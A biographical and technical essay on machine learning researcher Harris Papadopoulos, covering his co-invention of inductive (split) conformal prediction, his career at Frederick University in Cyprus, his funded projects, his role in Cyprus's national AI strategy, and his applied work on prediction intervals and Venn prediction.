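# Harris Papadopoulos: a professional biography, from Royal Holloway to Frederick University, Cyprus

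## Training at Royal Holloway and the inductive method

Harris Papadopoulos is a machine learning researcher and an associate professor at Frederick University in Cyprus. He works on conformal prediction, a method that turns any model's predictions into sets or intervals that contain the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. He made his best-known contribution as a doctoral student at Royal Holloway, University of London. In 2002 he and three colleagues there published a version of the method that fits the underlying model only once, which made it practical for large data sets and for models that are slow to train. They called it the inductive confidence machine, but it is now usually called inductive conformal prediction or split conformal prediction.

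### The Computer Learning Research Centre

Alexander Gammerman started the group in which Papadopoulos trained. Gammerman came to Royal Holloway in 1993 and became head of computer science in 1995. Vladimir Vovk (2025) recalls in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* that Gammerman took the headship with some misgivings and proposed a machine learning group, and that the college's principal readily agreed. Gammerman's first two hires were Vladimir Vapnik and Vovk himself. Vapnik came part-time and was writing a book that covered support vector machines (a type of classifier). Vovk was a mathematician who had studied in Moscow under Andrei Kolmogorov, the founder of modern probability theory.

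Conformal prediction grew out of conversations among Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in the summer of 1996. Vovk contributed a theory of what makes a sequence of observations look random, and Vapnik contributed the assumption that the data are independent draws from one distribution, which Vovk had until then thought too narrow to take seriously. Together these ideas suggest a way to predict the answer for a new case, which is to try each possible answer and measure how odd the whole sequence would look if it were true. An answer that makes the sequence very odd is probably wrong. Nobody can compute the ideal measure of oddness in Kolmogorov's theory, so the group replaced it with scores from ordinary learning algorithms. The three published a first, crude form of the method in 1998, and Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders published the general form in 1999.

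Gammerman has co-directed the Computer Learning Research Centre since it was founded in 1998. The centre, now called the Centre for Reliable Machine Learning, lists among its members Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who founded statistical learning theory; Chris Watkins, who invented the reinforcement learning method Q-learning; Glenn Shafer, of the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence; and Leonid Levin, a co-founder of the theory of NP-completeness. Ray Solomonoff, Jorma Rissanen and Chris Wallace, pioneers of the idea that learning is a kind of data compression, were fellows at various times. The list spans many years, so some of them may not have been there when Papadopoulos was a student. His known collaborators from that time are his supervisors and Kostas Proedrou, another of the 30 or so doctoral students whom Gammerman supervised or co-supervised.

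Papadopoulos took both his degrees in this department. According to Frederick University's *Academic Personnel Short Profile / Short CV*, he completed a BSc in computer science in 1999 with the project "Implementing a Turing Machine using String Rewriting". A Turing machine is the standard abstract model of a computer, and string rewriting can imitate one by replacing pieces of text according to fixed rules. He completed his PhD, titled "Qualified Predictions for Large Data Sets", in 2004 under the supervision of Gammerman and Vovk. The CV lists no starting date for the doctorate. He is still a visiting fellow at the college.

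### What the original method costs

In the thesis title, a "qualified" prediction means one that comes with a measure of confidence. The group could already produce such predictions in 1999, but had trouble doing so for large data sets.

Full conformal prediction, also called transductive, tests a candidate label for a new case by adding the case to the training data with that label and training the model on the result. The computer then scores every example for nonconformity, meaning how badly it fits with the others. A common score is the size of the model's error on the example. If the new case scores worse than nearly all the rest, the computer rejects the label. It repeats this procedure for every candidate label and every new case, so 1,000 test cases with 10 possible labels require 10,000 training runs, compared with one for the inductive version.

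When the answer is a number, there are infinitely many candidates, so the full method is workable only where algebra offers a shortcut. By 2001 members of the group had found a good one for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. Vapnik had proposed transduction, which means reasoning directly from the training examples to a new case without first forming a general rule, partly to save computation. In conformal prediction it had the opposite effect, as Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues (2002) remarked in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*, because the computation had to start again for every test example.

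### How the inductive method works

The 2002 version puts the general rule back in. Its steps are these:

1. Split the training data in two. The larger part is the proper training set; the smaller part, with k examples, is the calibration set.
2. Fit the model once, on the proper training set only.
3. Score each calibration example. In regression the simplest score is the absolute error, αᵢ = |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|, where yᵢ is the true answer and ŷᵢ the model's prediction.
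4. For a new case with prediction ŷ, give each candidate answer y the score αₖ₊₁ = |y − ŷ| and rank it among the calibration scores.
5. Output every candidate whose rank is not too extreme.

The ranking takes the form of a p-value:

p(y) = #{i = 1, …, k + 1 : αᵢ ≥ αₖ₊₁} / (k + 1)

The p-value p(y) is the share of the k + 1 scores that are at least as large as the score of the candidate y. For a confidence level of 1 − δ, the prediction set holds every y with p(y) > δ. In regression, this set is an interval centred on ŷ whose half-width is one of the calibration errors, so the computer doesn't have to try candidates one at a time.

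If the calibration set has 99 examples and the user wants 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the half-width of the interval is the 95th smallest absolute error, since 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95. If that error is 3 and the model predicts 20 for a new case, the interval runs from 17 to 23. The p-value formula gives the same result. The candidate 23 has a score of 3, and five calibration errors are at least that large (the 95th to the 99th, if there are no ties). Counting the candidate itself makes six, so p = 6/100, which is above δ, and 23 is included. The candidate 24 has a score of 4, and at most four calibration errors are that large, so p is at most 5/100 and 24 is excluded.

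The guarantee is that coverage, the share of cases in which the interval contains the true answer, is on average at least 1 − δ. This holds under exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the data is equally probable, which is slightly weaker than independent draws from one distribution. Papadopoulos and colleagues stated their theorem for independent draws, but their proof relies mainly on the orderings being equally probable. Once the proper training set is fixed, each of the other 100 examples (the 99 for calibration and the new one) is equally likely to be in the new example's place. The interval misses the true answer only if the new example has one of the five largest errors, and the probability of that is at most 5 in 100. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, although its large calibration errors make the intervals wide.

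The guarantee is an average over cases and does not extend to each kind of case. If a tenth of the houses on a market are luxury homes, intervals that cover 99% of the ordinary houses and only 59% of the luxury ones still reach 95% overall. The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, stresses that a user has only one such set, and that an unlucky one can leave the true miss rate well above the target. With a 95% target, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 2 percentage points with 99 calibration examples and about 0.7 with 999.

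### The two papers of 2002

Papadopoulos, Proedrou and two colleagues presented a first version of the regression paper in January 2002, at a symposium on artificial intelligence and mathematics in Fort Lauderdale, Florida. The paper then appeared in the proceedings of that year's European Conference on Machine Learning. The main experiment used Boston Housing, a standard data set of 506 house values between $5,000 and $50,000, each with 13 attributes. They split it 100 times into 382 examples for training, 99 for calibration and 25 for testing. Their underlying model was ridge regression with three kernels, which are functions that let a linear method fit curves.

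With the absolute error as the score, the intervals covered between 93.6% and 97.7% of test cases at the 90% level, 97.2% to 98.6% at the 95% level, and 98.8% to 99.6% at the 99% level. Papadopoulos and colleagues took this as confirmation of the theory, and as far as safety goes it is. But with 99 calibration examples and no ties, coverage at the 90% level should average 90%, and all three kernels exceeded that by at least 3.6 points. One kernel also covered less at the 95% level (97.2%) than at the 90% level (97.7%). This cannot happen if both numbers come from the same runs, because the wider interval contains the narrower one. Papadopoulos and colleagues do not comment on either discrepancy.

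They also compared their interval widths with those from two earlier full versions for ridge regression, from 1999 and 2001. The widths below, obtained with a polynomial kernel, are in thousands of dollars.

| Method | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive, mean width | 10.8 | 12.7 | 17.5 |
| Full (1999), mean width | 12.4 | 16.7 | 28.8 |
| Inductive, median width | 9.5 | 11.8 | 15.6 |
| Full (2001), median width | 7.5 | 9.3 | 18.8 |

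The inductive intervals were narrower than those of the 1999 version at all three confidence levels. Compared with the 2001 version, they were about 27% wider at 90% and 95% confidence and 17% narrower at 99%. The paper calls this difference "small", which seems to understate it at 90% and 95%. The narrowest intervals at 99% confidence had a median width of $15,000, a third of the price range. They came from a score that divides each error by a prediction of its size, an early form of the normalized measures that Papadopoulos later developed.

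Two larger data sets of 8,192 examples each showed that the method could handle more data. One covered customers turned away from simulated banks, and the other covered processor use on a university computer. The paper's sole aim was speed, but it gives no running times, only the argument that the model needs to be fitted just once.

Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman wrote the companion paper on classification without Proedrou. *Qualified predictions for large data sets in the case of pattern recognition* (2002) applied the inductive idea to nearest neighbours, an algorithm that labels a case from the most similar training examples. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning and Applications, and its title is almost the same as that of the thesis.

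### The thesis, and the price of splitting

The thesis extended the inductive method to a wider range of algorithms. According to its summary in *Abstracts of Recent PhDs* (2009), Papadopoulos implemented four inductive machines: nearest neighbours and neural networks for classification, and ridge regression and nearest neighbours for regression. He also compared their running times with those of the full versions and found the inductive machines far faster.

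The inductive method's speed advantage is clearest with neural networks, because they are slow to train. *Inductive Conformal Prediction* (2008), a book chapter Papadopoulos wrote after his move to Cyprus, gives timings for three standard data sets. One of them, Satellite, has 4,435 training images and 2,000 test images of six kinds of soil. The inductive method took 1,077 seconds on it. The plain network, with no confidence measures, took 1,321 seconds because it trained on more examples. For the full method, Papadopoulos estimated 183 days, based on 12,000 training runs of 1,321 seconds each. On Shuttle, the largest data set, the estimate was 53 years. He did not run the full method on any of the three, so these are calculations, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

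The same chapter reports how splitting the data affected accuracy, since the model cannot train on the calibration examples. On Satellite, setting aside 199 examples raised the network's error rate from 10.24% to 10.40%. On Segment, a smaller set of outdoor images, the rate rose from 3.20% to 3.46%. On Shuttle, with 43,500 training examples, it did not change. The prediction sets were also informative. At 95% confidence, 84% of the Satellite sets contained a single label, and 4.67% of all the Satellite sets missed the true label. On Shuttle, 6.48% missed it, above the 5% target. That is about two standard deviations above the rate expected with a calibration set of 999 examples, so it may be due to chance variation, which the guarantee permits.

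Splitting also makes the ranking coarser. With k calibration examples, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(k + 1). At 95% confidence, the method therefore needs at least 19 calibration examples to exclude any value; with fewer, the interval is the entire number line. At 99% confidence, it needs at least 99. Papadopoulos chose calibration sets of 99, 199 and 999 examples so that the usual confidence levels would fall exactly on a rank.

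Researchers were still studying how best to divide the data more than twenty years later. In *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026) point out that most users choose a fixed or arbitrary ratio without a principled reason. More training data makes the model more accurate. More calibration data narrows the range of average coverage, which lies between 1 − δ and 1 − δ + 1/(k + 1) for k calibration examples. Both effects influence the width of the interval. Das and colleagues derive the ratio that gives the shortest intervals for several types of regression, so users can now partly control the loss that Papadopoulos called negligible, which matters most when data are scarce.

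### Credit and present use

Others invented conformal prediction and published the first papers on it before Papadopoulos had finished his BSc. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a widely read tutorial by Anastasios Angelopoulos and Stephen Bates, names Vovk as its co-inventor with Gammerman, Vapnik and others. Papadopoulos, Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman share the credit for the inductive version in regression. Papadopoulos is listed first, but the order of names does not establish who had the idea.

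Other members of the group also published on the inductive method in 2002. Vovk presented the inductive confidence machine in a theoretical paper, "On-line confidence machines are well-calibrated", now listed first in *Conformal prediction (old series of working papers)*. Surkov, Gammerman and Vovk presented it at a data mining workshop in *Inductive Confidence Machine for pattern recognition*. Proedrou, Ilia Nouretdinov, Vovk and Gammerman described the full method for nearest neighbours in *Transductive Confidence Machines for Pattern Recognition*, and cited the four-author regression paper as an example of the inductive approach.

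Researchers now use the method in medical diagnosis, finance, robotics and computer vision, among other fields. It is also applied to large language models, where most of the work, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), aims to guarantee that a set of outputs contains an acceptable answer. Much current research keeps the 2002 steps and adds to them. Fang studies data that arrive one at a time and drift, so that exchangeability fails. Fang's method adds a safety margin to an existing technique that widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them after a success. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression*, predict whole probability distributions instead of single numbers. They describe each distribution by a list of coefficients, then split, fit, score and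 rank much as in the Boston Housing experiment.

Both papers cite Papadopoulos, but neither assigns credit quite correctly. Tran and colleagues cite his 2008 chapter as the source of split conformal prediction, which leaves out Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman. Fang correctly cites the four-author paper for the split version, but also cites it, alongside a 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, as a source for conformal prediction in general. The general method was already at least three years old when the four-author paper appeared.

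## Posts in Cyprus, the laboratory and public advice

Papadopoulos became a lecturer at the Frederick Institute of Technology, a private college in Nicosia, in September 2004, the year he completed his doctorate. He has worked there ever since. The institute became Frederick University in autumn 2007, so his CV at the university lists a new employer from October of that year but the same rank. He became an assistant professor in February 2016 and an associate professor in March 2024.

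The CV is undated, and the 2024 promotion is the latest post on it. There is no sign of a further promotion by December 2026. *Preface* (Papadopoulos, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the introduction to a conference volume, gives his affiliation as Frederick University's Computational Intelligence Laboratory (COIN) but does not give his rank.

### From college to university

The institute dates from 1965, according to *Frederick Institute of Technology*, its entry in EQAR, the European register for quality assurance in higher education. By 2007, its founders had wanted a university for more than 15 years, partly to shed the college's reputation as a vocational school, Financial Mirror (2007) reported. Cyprus did not pass the law that made private universities possible until 2006. On 12 September 2007, the Council of Ministers decided to establish Frederick University, according to the university's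 *About us*.

Frederick University describes itself in *Accreditation & Recognition* as the first private university to receive a licence in Cyprus. But according to Cyprus Mail's *New universities*, the cabinet gave three private colleges university status in the same decision. The other two became the European University Cyprus and the University of Nicosia, so if Frederick came first, it was at most a formality.

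The main change for students was that graduates no longer had to apply to a state council to have their degrees recognised. The university also recruited academics from abroad and paid them in line with salaries at the state-run University of Cyprus. Financial Mirror reported an annual budget of 11 million Cyprus pounds (€18.8 million), up from between 7.5 and 8 million. The first licence came with a four-year probation, during which the university hoped to grow from 3,000 students to between 4,500 and 5,000.

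Managers expected research grants to pay for some of this growth. Papadopoulos already had one, for a project on medical diagnosis that began in 2006. EQAR still lists the old institute as a separate institution that offers bachelor's degrees and shorter courses.

### The continuing tie to Royal Holloway

Papadopoulos has been a visiting fellow at Royal Holloway since December 2008. He and his former supervisors also shared a research grant and a doctoral student.

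The grant was for a project on osteoporosis, a bone disease that makes fractures more likely. Doctors usually diagnose it by measuring the density of the bones with a special X-ray scan. *Osteoporosis Risk Assessment with Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Outputs* (2013) describes an attempt to estimate a patient's risk before the scan, from known risk factors. The researchers collected patient data from clinics in Cyprus. They used Venn prediction, a relative of conformal prediction that outputs several probabilities for each label, one of which is guaranteed to be calibrated. (A calibrated probability matches how often the event happens: of all patients given a 30% risk, about 30% have the disease.)

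According to Royal Holloway's records, the project ran from 1 September 2011 to 31 August 2013 with £28,215 from the Research Promotion Foundation of Cyprus. The records list Gammerman as principal investigator and Vovk as co-investigator, whereas Papadopoulos's CV lists him as project coordinator. Both can be correct if Gammerman led the British part of a project that Papadopoulos ran from Cyprus. In that case, the £28,215 is probably only the college's share of the budget.

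The college also links several papers to the grant, including two that Vovk wrote in September 2012. One is about inductive conformal predictors, the method of the 2002 papers. In the other, Vovk proposed cross-conformal prediction, which aims to combine the speed of the inductive method with the more precise predictions of the full one. Vovk had only experimental evidence that its error rates were correct. If the records are right, a Cypriot grant for work on a bone disease also supported new theory about the method that Papadopoulos had helped to invent.

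One of the papers the college links to the project, *Regression conformal prediction with nearest neighbours* by Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman, appeared in April 2011, five months before the grant began. The link looks wrong, since the grant can hardly have paid for the paper. The paper shows that the three were still working together nearly seven years after Papadopoulos had taken his post in Cyprus.

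Antonis Lamprou, the shared student, submitted a doctoral thesis at Royal Holloway in July 2016, *Reliable Confidence Measures and Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Outputs in Classification Algorithms*. Papadopoulos and Gammerman supervised it, and Vovk was an adviser. Lamprou (2016) returned to the osteoporosis data and compared five ways of choosing which risk factors to use. The thesis also covers abdominal pain in children and the risk of stroke, and it applies the inductive idea to Venn prediction to make it faster.

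### COIN

Papadopoulos leads COIN, which works on subjects including machine learning, language processing, recommender systems and optimization. It specializes in machine learning that attaches a valid measure of uncertainty to each prediction. Frederick University's profile of the lab, *COIN Computational Intelligence Research Lab*, is undated, but it includes a project that started in 2023, so its figures are from that year or later.

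At that time the laboratory had three academics, two postdoctoral researchers and four doctoral students. Besides Papadopoulos, the academics were Andreas Constantinides, who works on evolutionary computation, and Savvas Pericleous, who works on optimization and algebraic geometry. The other two staff members, presumably the postdoctoral researchers, were Christos Mammides, who analyses sound recordings to monitor wildlife, and Andreas Paisios, who works on conformal prediction and language.

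All four doctoral students had conformal prediction among their subjects:

- Charalambos Eliades studied conformal martingales, which are running bets against exchangeability. If the bet grows, the data have probably changed.
- Rafael Alexandrou worked on recommender systems.
- Themis Christodoulou worked on applications in telecommunications companies.
- Kostantinos Katsios worked on texts that can carry several labels at once.

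Counting Papadopoulos and Paisios, six of the nine people listed worked on conformal prediction. Constantinides, Pericleous and Mammides did not list it.

The laboratory puts the combined budget of its research projects at more than €6.5 million. That figure covers whole projects, including some led by other institutions, so it does not measure COIN's own income. The laboratory received more than €1.5 million over the three years before the profile was written. It reports more than 100 publications and names Royal Holloway's Centre for Reliable Machine Learning as a close collaborator. It also consults for companies, including a large investment advisory firm that it does not name.

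### Funded projects

Papadopoulos's CV lists ten funded projects. Cyprus's Research and Innovation Foundation, formerly the Research Promotion Foundation, paid for nine of them. The other, BIOMON, received money from Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme. The years and roles below come from the CV, and the lead partners come from the laboratory's profile. A work-package leader is responsible for one part of a project.

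| Field | Project | Years | His role | Lead partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Conformal prediction for diagnosis | 2006–2010 | Coordinator | Not listed |
| Medicine | Osteoporosis risk | 2011–2013 | Coordinator | Frederick Research Center |
| Medicine | AtheroRisk | 2022–2024 | Work-package leader | Cyprus University of Technology |
| Ionosphere | Use of HF radio frequencies over Cyprus | 2011–2013 | Co-principal investigator | Frederick Research Center |
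| Ionosphere | Earthquake signatures | 2014–2016 | Co-investigator | Frederick Research Center |
| Ionosphere | EHISOC | 2020–2023 | Work-package leader | Frederick Research Center |
| Tourism | EnterCY | 2019–2022 | Coordinator | Frederick Research Center |
| Building waste | DEFEAT | 2020–2023 | Work-package leader | Frederick Research Center |
| Birds | BIOMON | 2022–2024 | Coordinator | Frederick University |
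| Plants | PHENOTYPOS | 2024–2027 | Coordinator for the Frederick Research Center | University of Cyprus |

The CV and the profile differ in a few places. In the profile, DEFEAT starts in 2022 instead of 2020, and PHENOTYPOS in 2023 instead of 2024. The profile also lists a forecasting service for the ionosphere over Cyprus, a 2012 project that is missing from the CV, but it leaves out the medical project of 2006.

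AtheroRisk continued one of the subjects of Lamprou's thesis. Fatty deposits, or plaques, in the carotid arteries of the neck can cause strokes. The project used ultrasound to look for signs of instability in the appearance and movement of these plaques.

The ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, bends high-frequency (HF) radio waves back to the ground, so they can travel beyond the horizon. Two of the projects measured and modelled how crowded these frequencies are over Cyprus and how signals interfere with one another. The third, a joint project with Romania, looked for traces of European earthquakes in the ionosphere.

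The remaining four projects have little in common except a use for machine learning. EnterCY built a platform to promote Cyprus to tourists. DEFEAT aimed to make a fire-resistant insulating façade from construction and demolition waste. The CV does not describe Papadopoulos's part in DEFEAT, but he co-wrote a 2023 paper on detecting such waste with deep learning, which is probably the connection. In BIOMON, researchers used sound recordings to survey birds on European farmland, which suits Mammides's expertise. PHENOTYPOS is a facility for measuring whole plants, intended to make crops more productive and more resilient to climate change.

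Only the two earliest medical projects have conformal or Venn prediction in their titles. Judging by the titles, funders since 2014 have mostly paid Papadopoulos to apply machine learning to problems in other fields.

### The national AI strategy

From 2018 to 2020 Papadopoulos advised the Cypriot Ministry of Transport, Communications and Works as a member of a committee listed in his CV as the National Strategy Committee for Artificial Intelligence. In his CV he also lists himself as a co-author of the national AI strategy. The ministry's Department of Electronic Communications issued the strategy in Greek as *Εθνική Στρατηγική Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης (ΤΝ)*, dated 13 January 2020, and the Council of Ministers approved it the same month.

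The department credits the writing to its own staff and a team of experts, which supports the CV. But Papadopoulos was one of 16 experts, three of them from Frederick University, and the named drafter was an official, Angelos Thrasyvoulou. Officials first prepared an outline from the European Union's coordinated plan on AI, other countries' strategies and the experts' answers to a questionnaire. Working groups then revised it, and businesses, banks, public bodies and other academics could comment. No passage in the document is attributed to a particular expert.

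The strategy has four parts: investment, shared data, skills, and ethical and trustworthy AI. The last part sets out seven aims: privacy, human rights, transparency, equal treatment, security, care for the environment and society, and accountability. Transparency means that people affected by an AI system's decision should be able to learn what information influenced it. The security aim requires software to withstand attacks and have a fallback plan in case one succeeds.

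The department argued that a small country facing international competition cannot restrict AI on its own, for instance to protect certain companies or jobs, and that rules for AI have to come from broad international agreements. It therefore used the European Union's ethics guidelines as the basis for a Cypriot framework.

The boldest proposal is a National Committee for Ethical and Trustworthy AI, which would monitor AI research and its applications. It could investigate any programme within its remit whenever it chose, and its decisions would be binding. The strategy leaves the committee's design to a later study. *Cyprus AI Strategy Report*, an English summary by the European Commission's AI Watch, omits the power to investigate and the binding decisions, and describes a body that would only monitor developments and recommend legal and ethical reforms.

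Papadopoulos has given no known interview or public statement, in English or Greek, on AI risk, alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or regulation.

The 2020 strategy called for a group of experts to help carry it out and report to the responsible minister. Papadopoulos's CV shows no government role after 2020. In June 2020, the new Deputy Ministry of Research, Innovation and Digital Policy invited bids to write an action plan for the strategy. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* records that the government was reviewing the strategy by the time of a 2024 survey.

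A successor, the National AI Strategy 2032, followed in July 2026. According to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus sets out ambitious roadmap for artificial intelligence* (2026), the strategy treats AI as a national capability and warns that countries without their own plans may come to depend on technology developed elsewhere. It was open for public consultation in August, when Andreou and Tziouvas praised it in *Cyprus AI strategy is sound execution is what matters* (2026) for not trying to make Cyprus compete in every area of AI.

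## Research and co-authors since the doctorate

In *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression* (2024), Papadopoulos gives a practical reason for his research. Very few machine learning methods attach any measure of confidence to their predictions, although users need one wherever mistakes have serious consequences, such as in autonomous driving, robot control and medical decisions. *Harris Papadopoulos*, a bibliography on csauthors.net, lists at least 69 of his publications, including prefaces and editorials, with the latest from 2025.

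### Intervals that adapt to the case

In its simplest form, the inductive method gives every case an interval of the same width, so the intervals for easily predicted cases are wider than they need to be. A normalized nonconformity measure divides the model's error on a case by an estimate of the case's difficulty. If the calibration set gives a threshold of 1.5 for this ratio, a case of difficulty 1 gets an interval of plus or minus 1.5, and a case of difficulty 4 gets plus or minus 6.

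Papadopoulos, Gammerman and Vovk developed such measures for nearest-neighbours regression, which predicts the average answer of the k most similar training examples. They published two in *Normalized nonconformity measures for regression conformal prediction* (2008) and six in *Regression conformal prediction with nearest neighbours* three years later. In the 2011 paper they estimate difficulty in two ways. One is the distance from the case to its neighbours, written λ, where 1 is the median for the training examples. The other is the spread of the neighbours' answers, written ξ and scaled in the same way. The simplest of the six measures is

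α = |y − ŷ| / (γ + λ)

and the interval is ŷ ± q(γ + λ), where q is the threshold from the calibration set. The constant γ limits how strongly the width reacts to λ. They set it to 0.5 throughout, so a case half as far from its neighbours as the median has difficulty 1, and a case three and a half times as far has difficulty 4.

The coverage guarantee still holds because the computer scores the calibration examples and the new case by the same rule. A poor estimate of difficulty makes the intervals wider than necessary, but it cannot make them miss the true value too often on average. Normalizing also tends to even out coverage between easy and hard cases, though this is not guaranteed.

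The gain depends heavily on the data. In the 2011 paper's tests on six standard data sets, a measure that combines λ and ξ narrowed the median inductive interval on all of them at 95% confidence. The reduction was 32% for rejected customers in simulated banks, 29% for Boston house prices and only 4% for a simulated robot arm. The measures based on ξ alone sometimes did worse than the plain error. At 99% confidence, one of them gave wider intervals on both robot-arm data sets.

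The paper also gives the running times missing from the 2002 regression paper. On the four data sets with 8,192 examples, the full method took about two and a half hours and the inductive method 17 to 18 seconds, or 37 to 39 seconds with the new measures. The full method can use only the two measures based on λ alone. It adds the new case to the training data with a candidate answer, so ξ changes with every candidate, and the algebra that makes the computation feasible no longer applies.

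The 2002 regression paper contained a normalized measure for ridge regression, as the three colleagues acknowledged in 2011, so Proedrou shares the credit for the idea, although Papadopoulos wrote in 2024 that the 2008 paper introduced it. Papadopoulos also wrote that normalized measures have since become standard for inductive regression. This fits later work such as Bellotti's *Constructing normalized nonconformity measures based on maximizing predictive efficiency* (2020), which tunes the measure automatically to give efficient intervals.

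### Gaussian process regression

Gaussian process regression, a popular method, produces its own intervals. It treats the unknown relationship between inputs and answers as a random curve. The user chooses a covariance function, which specifies how closely the answers for similar inputs should agree. For each new case, the method returns a bell curve with a mean and a variance. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean, and a 99% interval extends 2.58.

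These multipliers are right only if the model's assumptions hold. A 99% interval is always 1.31 times as wide as a 95% one, however often large errors occur in the data. Papadopoulos demonstrated the problem with artificial data in which one observation in ten, on average, had ten times the usual noise. The ordinary 99% intervals missed 2.59% of test cases, more than twice the permitted share. The 90% intervals missed only 8.51%, so they were wider than necessary. The outliers had widened the model's bell curve, making it too broad in the middle but still too thin in the tails.

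Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman had seen the same failure in 2011 on real data, where ordinary 99% intervals missed 2% to 3% of cases. In a sole-author paper in 2024, Papadopoulos corrects it with full conformal prediction, which suits small data sets because it needs no separate calibration set.

Papadopoulos avoided testing every candidate answer by extending the algebra that colleagues had used for ridge regression in 2001. A Gaussian process prediction is a weighted sum of the training answers. If these include the candidate answer y for the new case, the error on each example i is a linear function of y, and the example's nonconformity score is |aᵢ + bᵢy| for fixed numbers aᵢ and bᵢ. The p-value of y depends only on how many examples score at least as high as the new case, and that count can change only at values of y where another example's score equals the new case's.

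For instance, if the new case has the score |y − 10| and a training example has the score |3 − 0.2y|, the two are equal at y = 8.75 and at about y = 10.83. The training example fits worse than the new case only between those points, so it counts towards the p-value only there. Each training example contributes at most two points. The computer sorts them all, counts the examples that fit worse in each stretch between neighbouring points, and keeps the stretches where the p-value is high enough. The result can in principle have gaps, but Papadopoulos found none in his experiments.

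He also normalized the scores by dividing each error by a root of the variance that the model assigns to the case when that case is left out of the training data. With a root parameter of 2, the divisor is the standard deviation. The variance depends on the inputs and not on the answers, so the scores still change in straight lines.

Papadopoulos tested the method on four small data sets. The table gives results for one, which lists the relative performance of 209 computer processors (CPUs). Both Gaussian process versions use the squared exponential covariance function, a common choice that produces smooth curves.

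| Method | Missed at 90% | Missed at 95% | Missed at 99% | Mean width at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian process | 12.58% | 9.33% | 5.55% | 170 |
| Conformal, normalized (root 2) | 10.96% | 5.17% | 1.05% | 253 |
| Conformal, not normalized | 10.57% | 5.55% | 1.24% | 537 |
| Full nearest neighbours (2011) | 9.38% | 4.55% | 0.62% | 545 |

At 99% confidence, the ordinary intervals failed to contain the true value more than five times as often as they should have. The conformal intervals had to be 49% wider to achieve the stated coverage on these data. Normalizing mattered almost as much as the coverage guarantee, because without it the mean width more than doubled.

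A competing inductive method shows why he chose the full method. It set aside a quarter of the training data, about 47 processors, for calibration. That was too few for 99% confidence, so some of its intervals were infinitely wide. At the same confidence level, intervals from three other ways of correcting the Gaussian process missed the true value in 2.25% to 3.16% of cases.

The new method was not better on every data set; on data about a servo motor, the nearest-neighbours method gave narrower intervals at 90% confidence. The best root parameter varied between data sets, usually from 2 to 4. The largest of the four data sets has only 506 examples, and Papadopoulos says the next step is a faster version for large data sets.

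### The ionosphere

Haris Haralambous, a colleague at Frederick University, works with Papadopoulos on the ionosphere. In *Reliable Prediction Intervals with Regression Neural Networks* (2011), they predicted the ionosphere's total electron content, the number of electrons along a line of sight. These electrons delay satellite signals, causing navigation errors. An operator who knows the highest plausible value can allow for the worst delay.

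They used more than 60,000 measurements from 1998 to 2009. A neural network predicted each measurement from the time of day, the day of the year and the level of sunspot activity. A second, simpler network predicted the size of the first network's error, which they used to normalize the scores. Normalization reduced the median interval width at 99% confidence from 38.17 units to 25.91, on a scale where the measurements run from 0 to 110. The intervals missed about 1% of cases both with and without normalization. The normalized intervals were wider at noon and in years with many sunspots, when the electron content varies more, than at night and in years with few sunspots.

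Papadopoulos and Haralambous shuffled the data before splitting them in half for training and testing. Shuffling makes the data exchangeable, but it also lets the network train on measurements from the same days as those it must predict. The results therefore show how well the intervals work for filling gaps in a record. Forecasting a future year from past ones would be a harder test, and the guarantee might not hold.

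### Venn prediction and medicine

In vesicoureteral reflux, urine flows back from a child's bladder towards the kidneys and can lead to a kidney infection. The main test for it is painful and exposes the child to radiation. Papadopoulos and George Anastassopoulos, of the Democritus University of Thrace in Greece, tried to estimate the risk of reflux from information doctors can collect without radiation. They published a first version, *Probabilistic Prediction for the Detection of Vesicoureteral Reflux* (2013), and then a journal article, *Vesicoureteral Reflux Detection with Reliable Probabilistic Outputs* (2015). The data covered 162 children with urinary tract infections, 30 of whom had reflux.

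They used Venn prediction, as in the osteoporosis project. The computer first labels the new child as not having reflux, adds the child to the data and trains a neural network. It sorts all the children into groups with similar network outputs, then takes the share of reflux cases in the new child's group as a probability. It then repeats the procedure with the child labelled as having reflux. If the child lands both times in a group with nine others, three of whom have reflux, the two probabilities are 3/10 and 4/10, so the doctor would see a risk of 30% to 40%.

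One of the two probabilities is based on the child's true diagnosis, and that one is calibrated, apart from chance variation. Nobody knows which one it is, but this matters little when the range between them is narrow. As in conformal prediction, the guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but a poor network produces wide ranges, or probabilities close to the average risk, which are of little use to the doctor.

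Because so few of the children had reflux, Papadopoulos and Anastassopoulos repeated the positive cases in the network's training data until there were as many as negative ones. An ordinary network trained on this data gave misleading probabilities. Venn prediction cut the calibration error from 0.035 to 0.004, where 0 is perfect. It also detected 76% of the reflux cases, compared with 70% for the ordinary network and 53% for the best earlier method. It correctly identified 84% of the children without reflux, compared with 93% for the earlier method.

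A test that misses a quarter of the affected children cannot replace the hospital examination, though a calibrated risk could help a doctor decide who needs it first. The figures are also uncertain because they are based on only 30 positive cases from one hospital. The two researchers seem to have chosen the input variables once, using all 162 children, which tends to make the results look better than they are.

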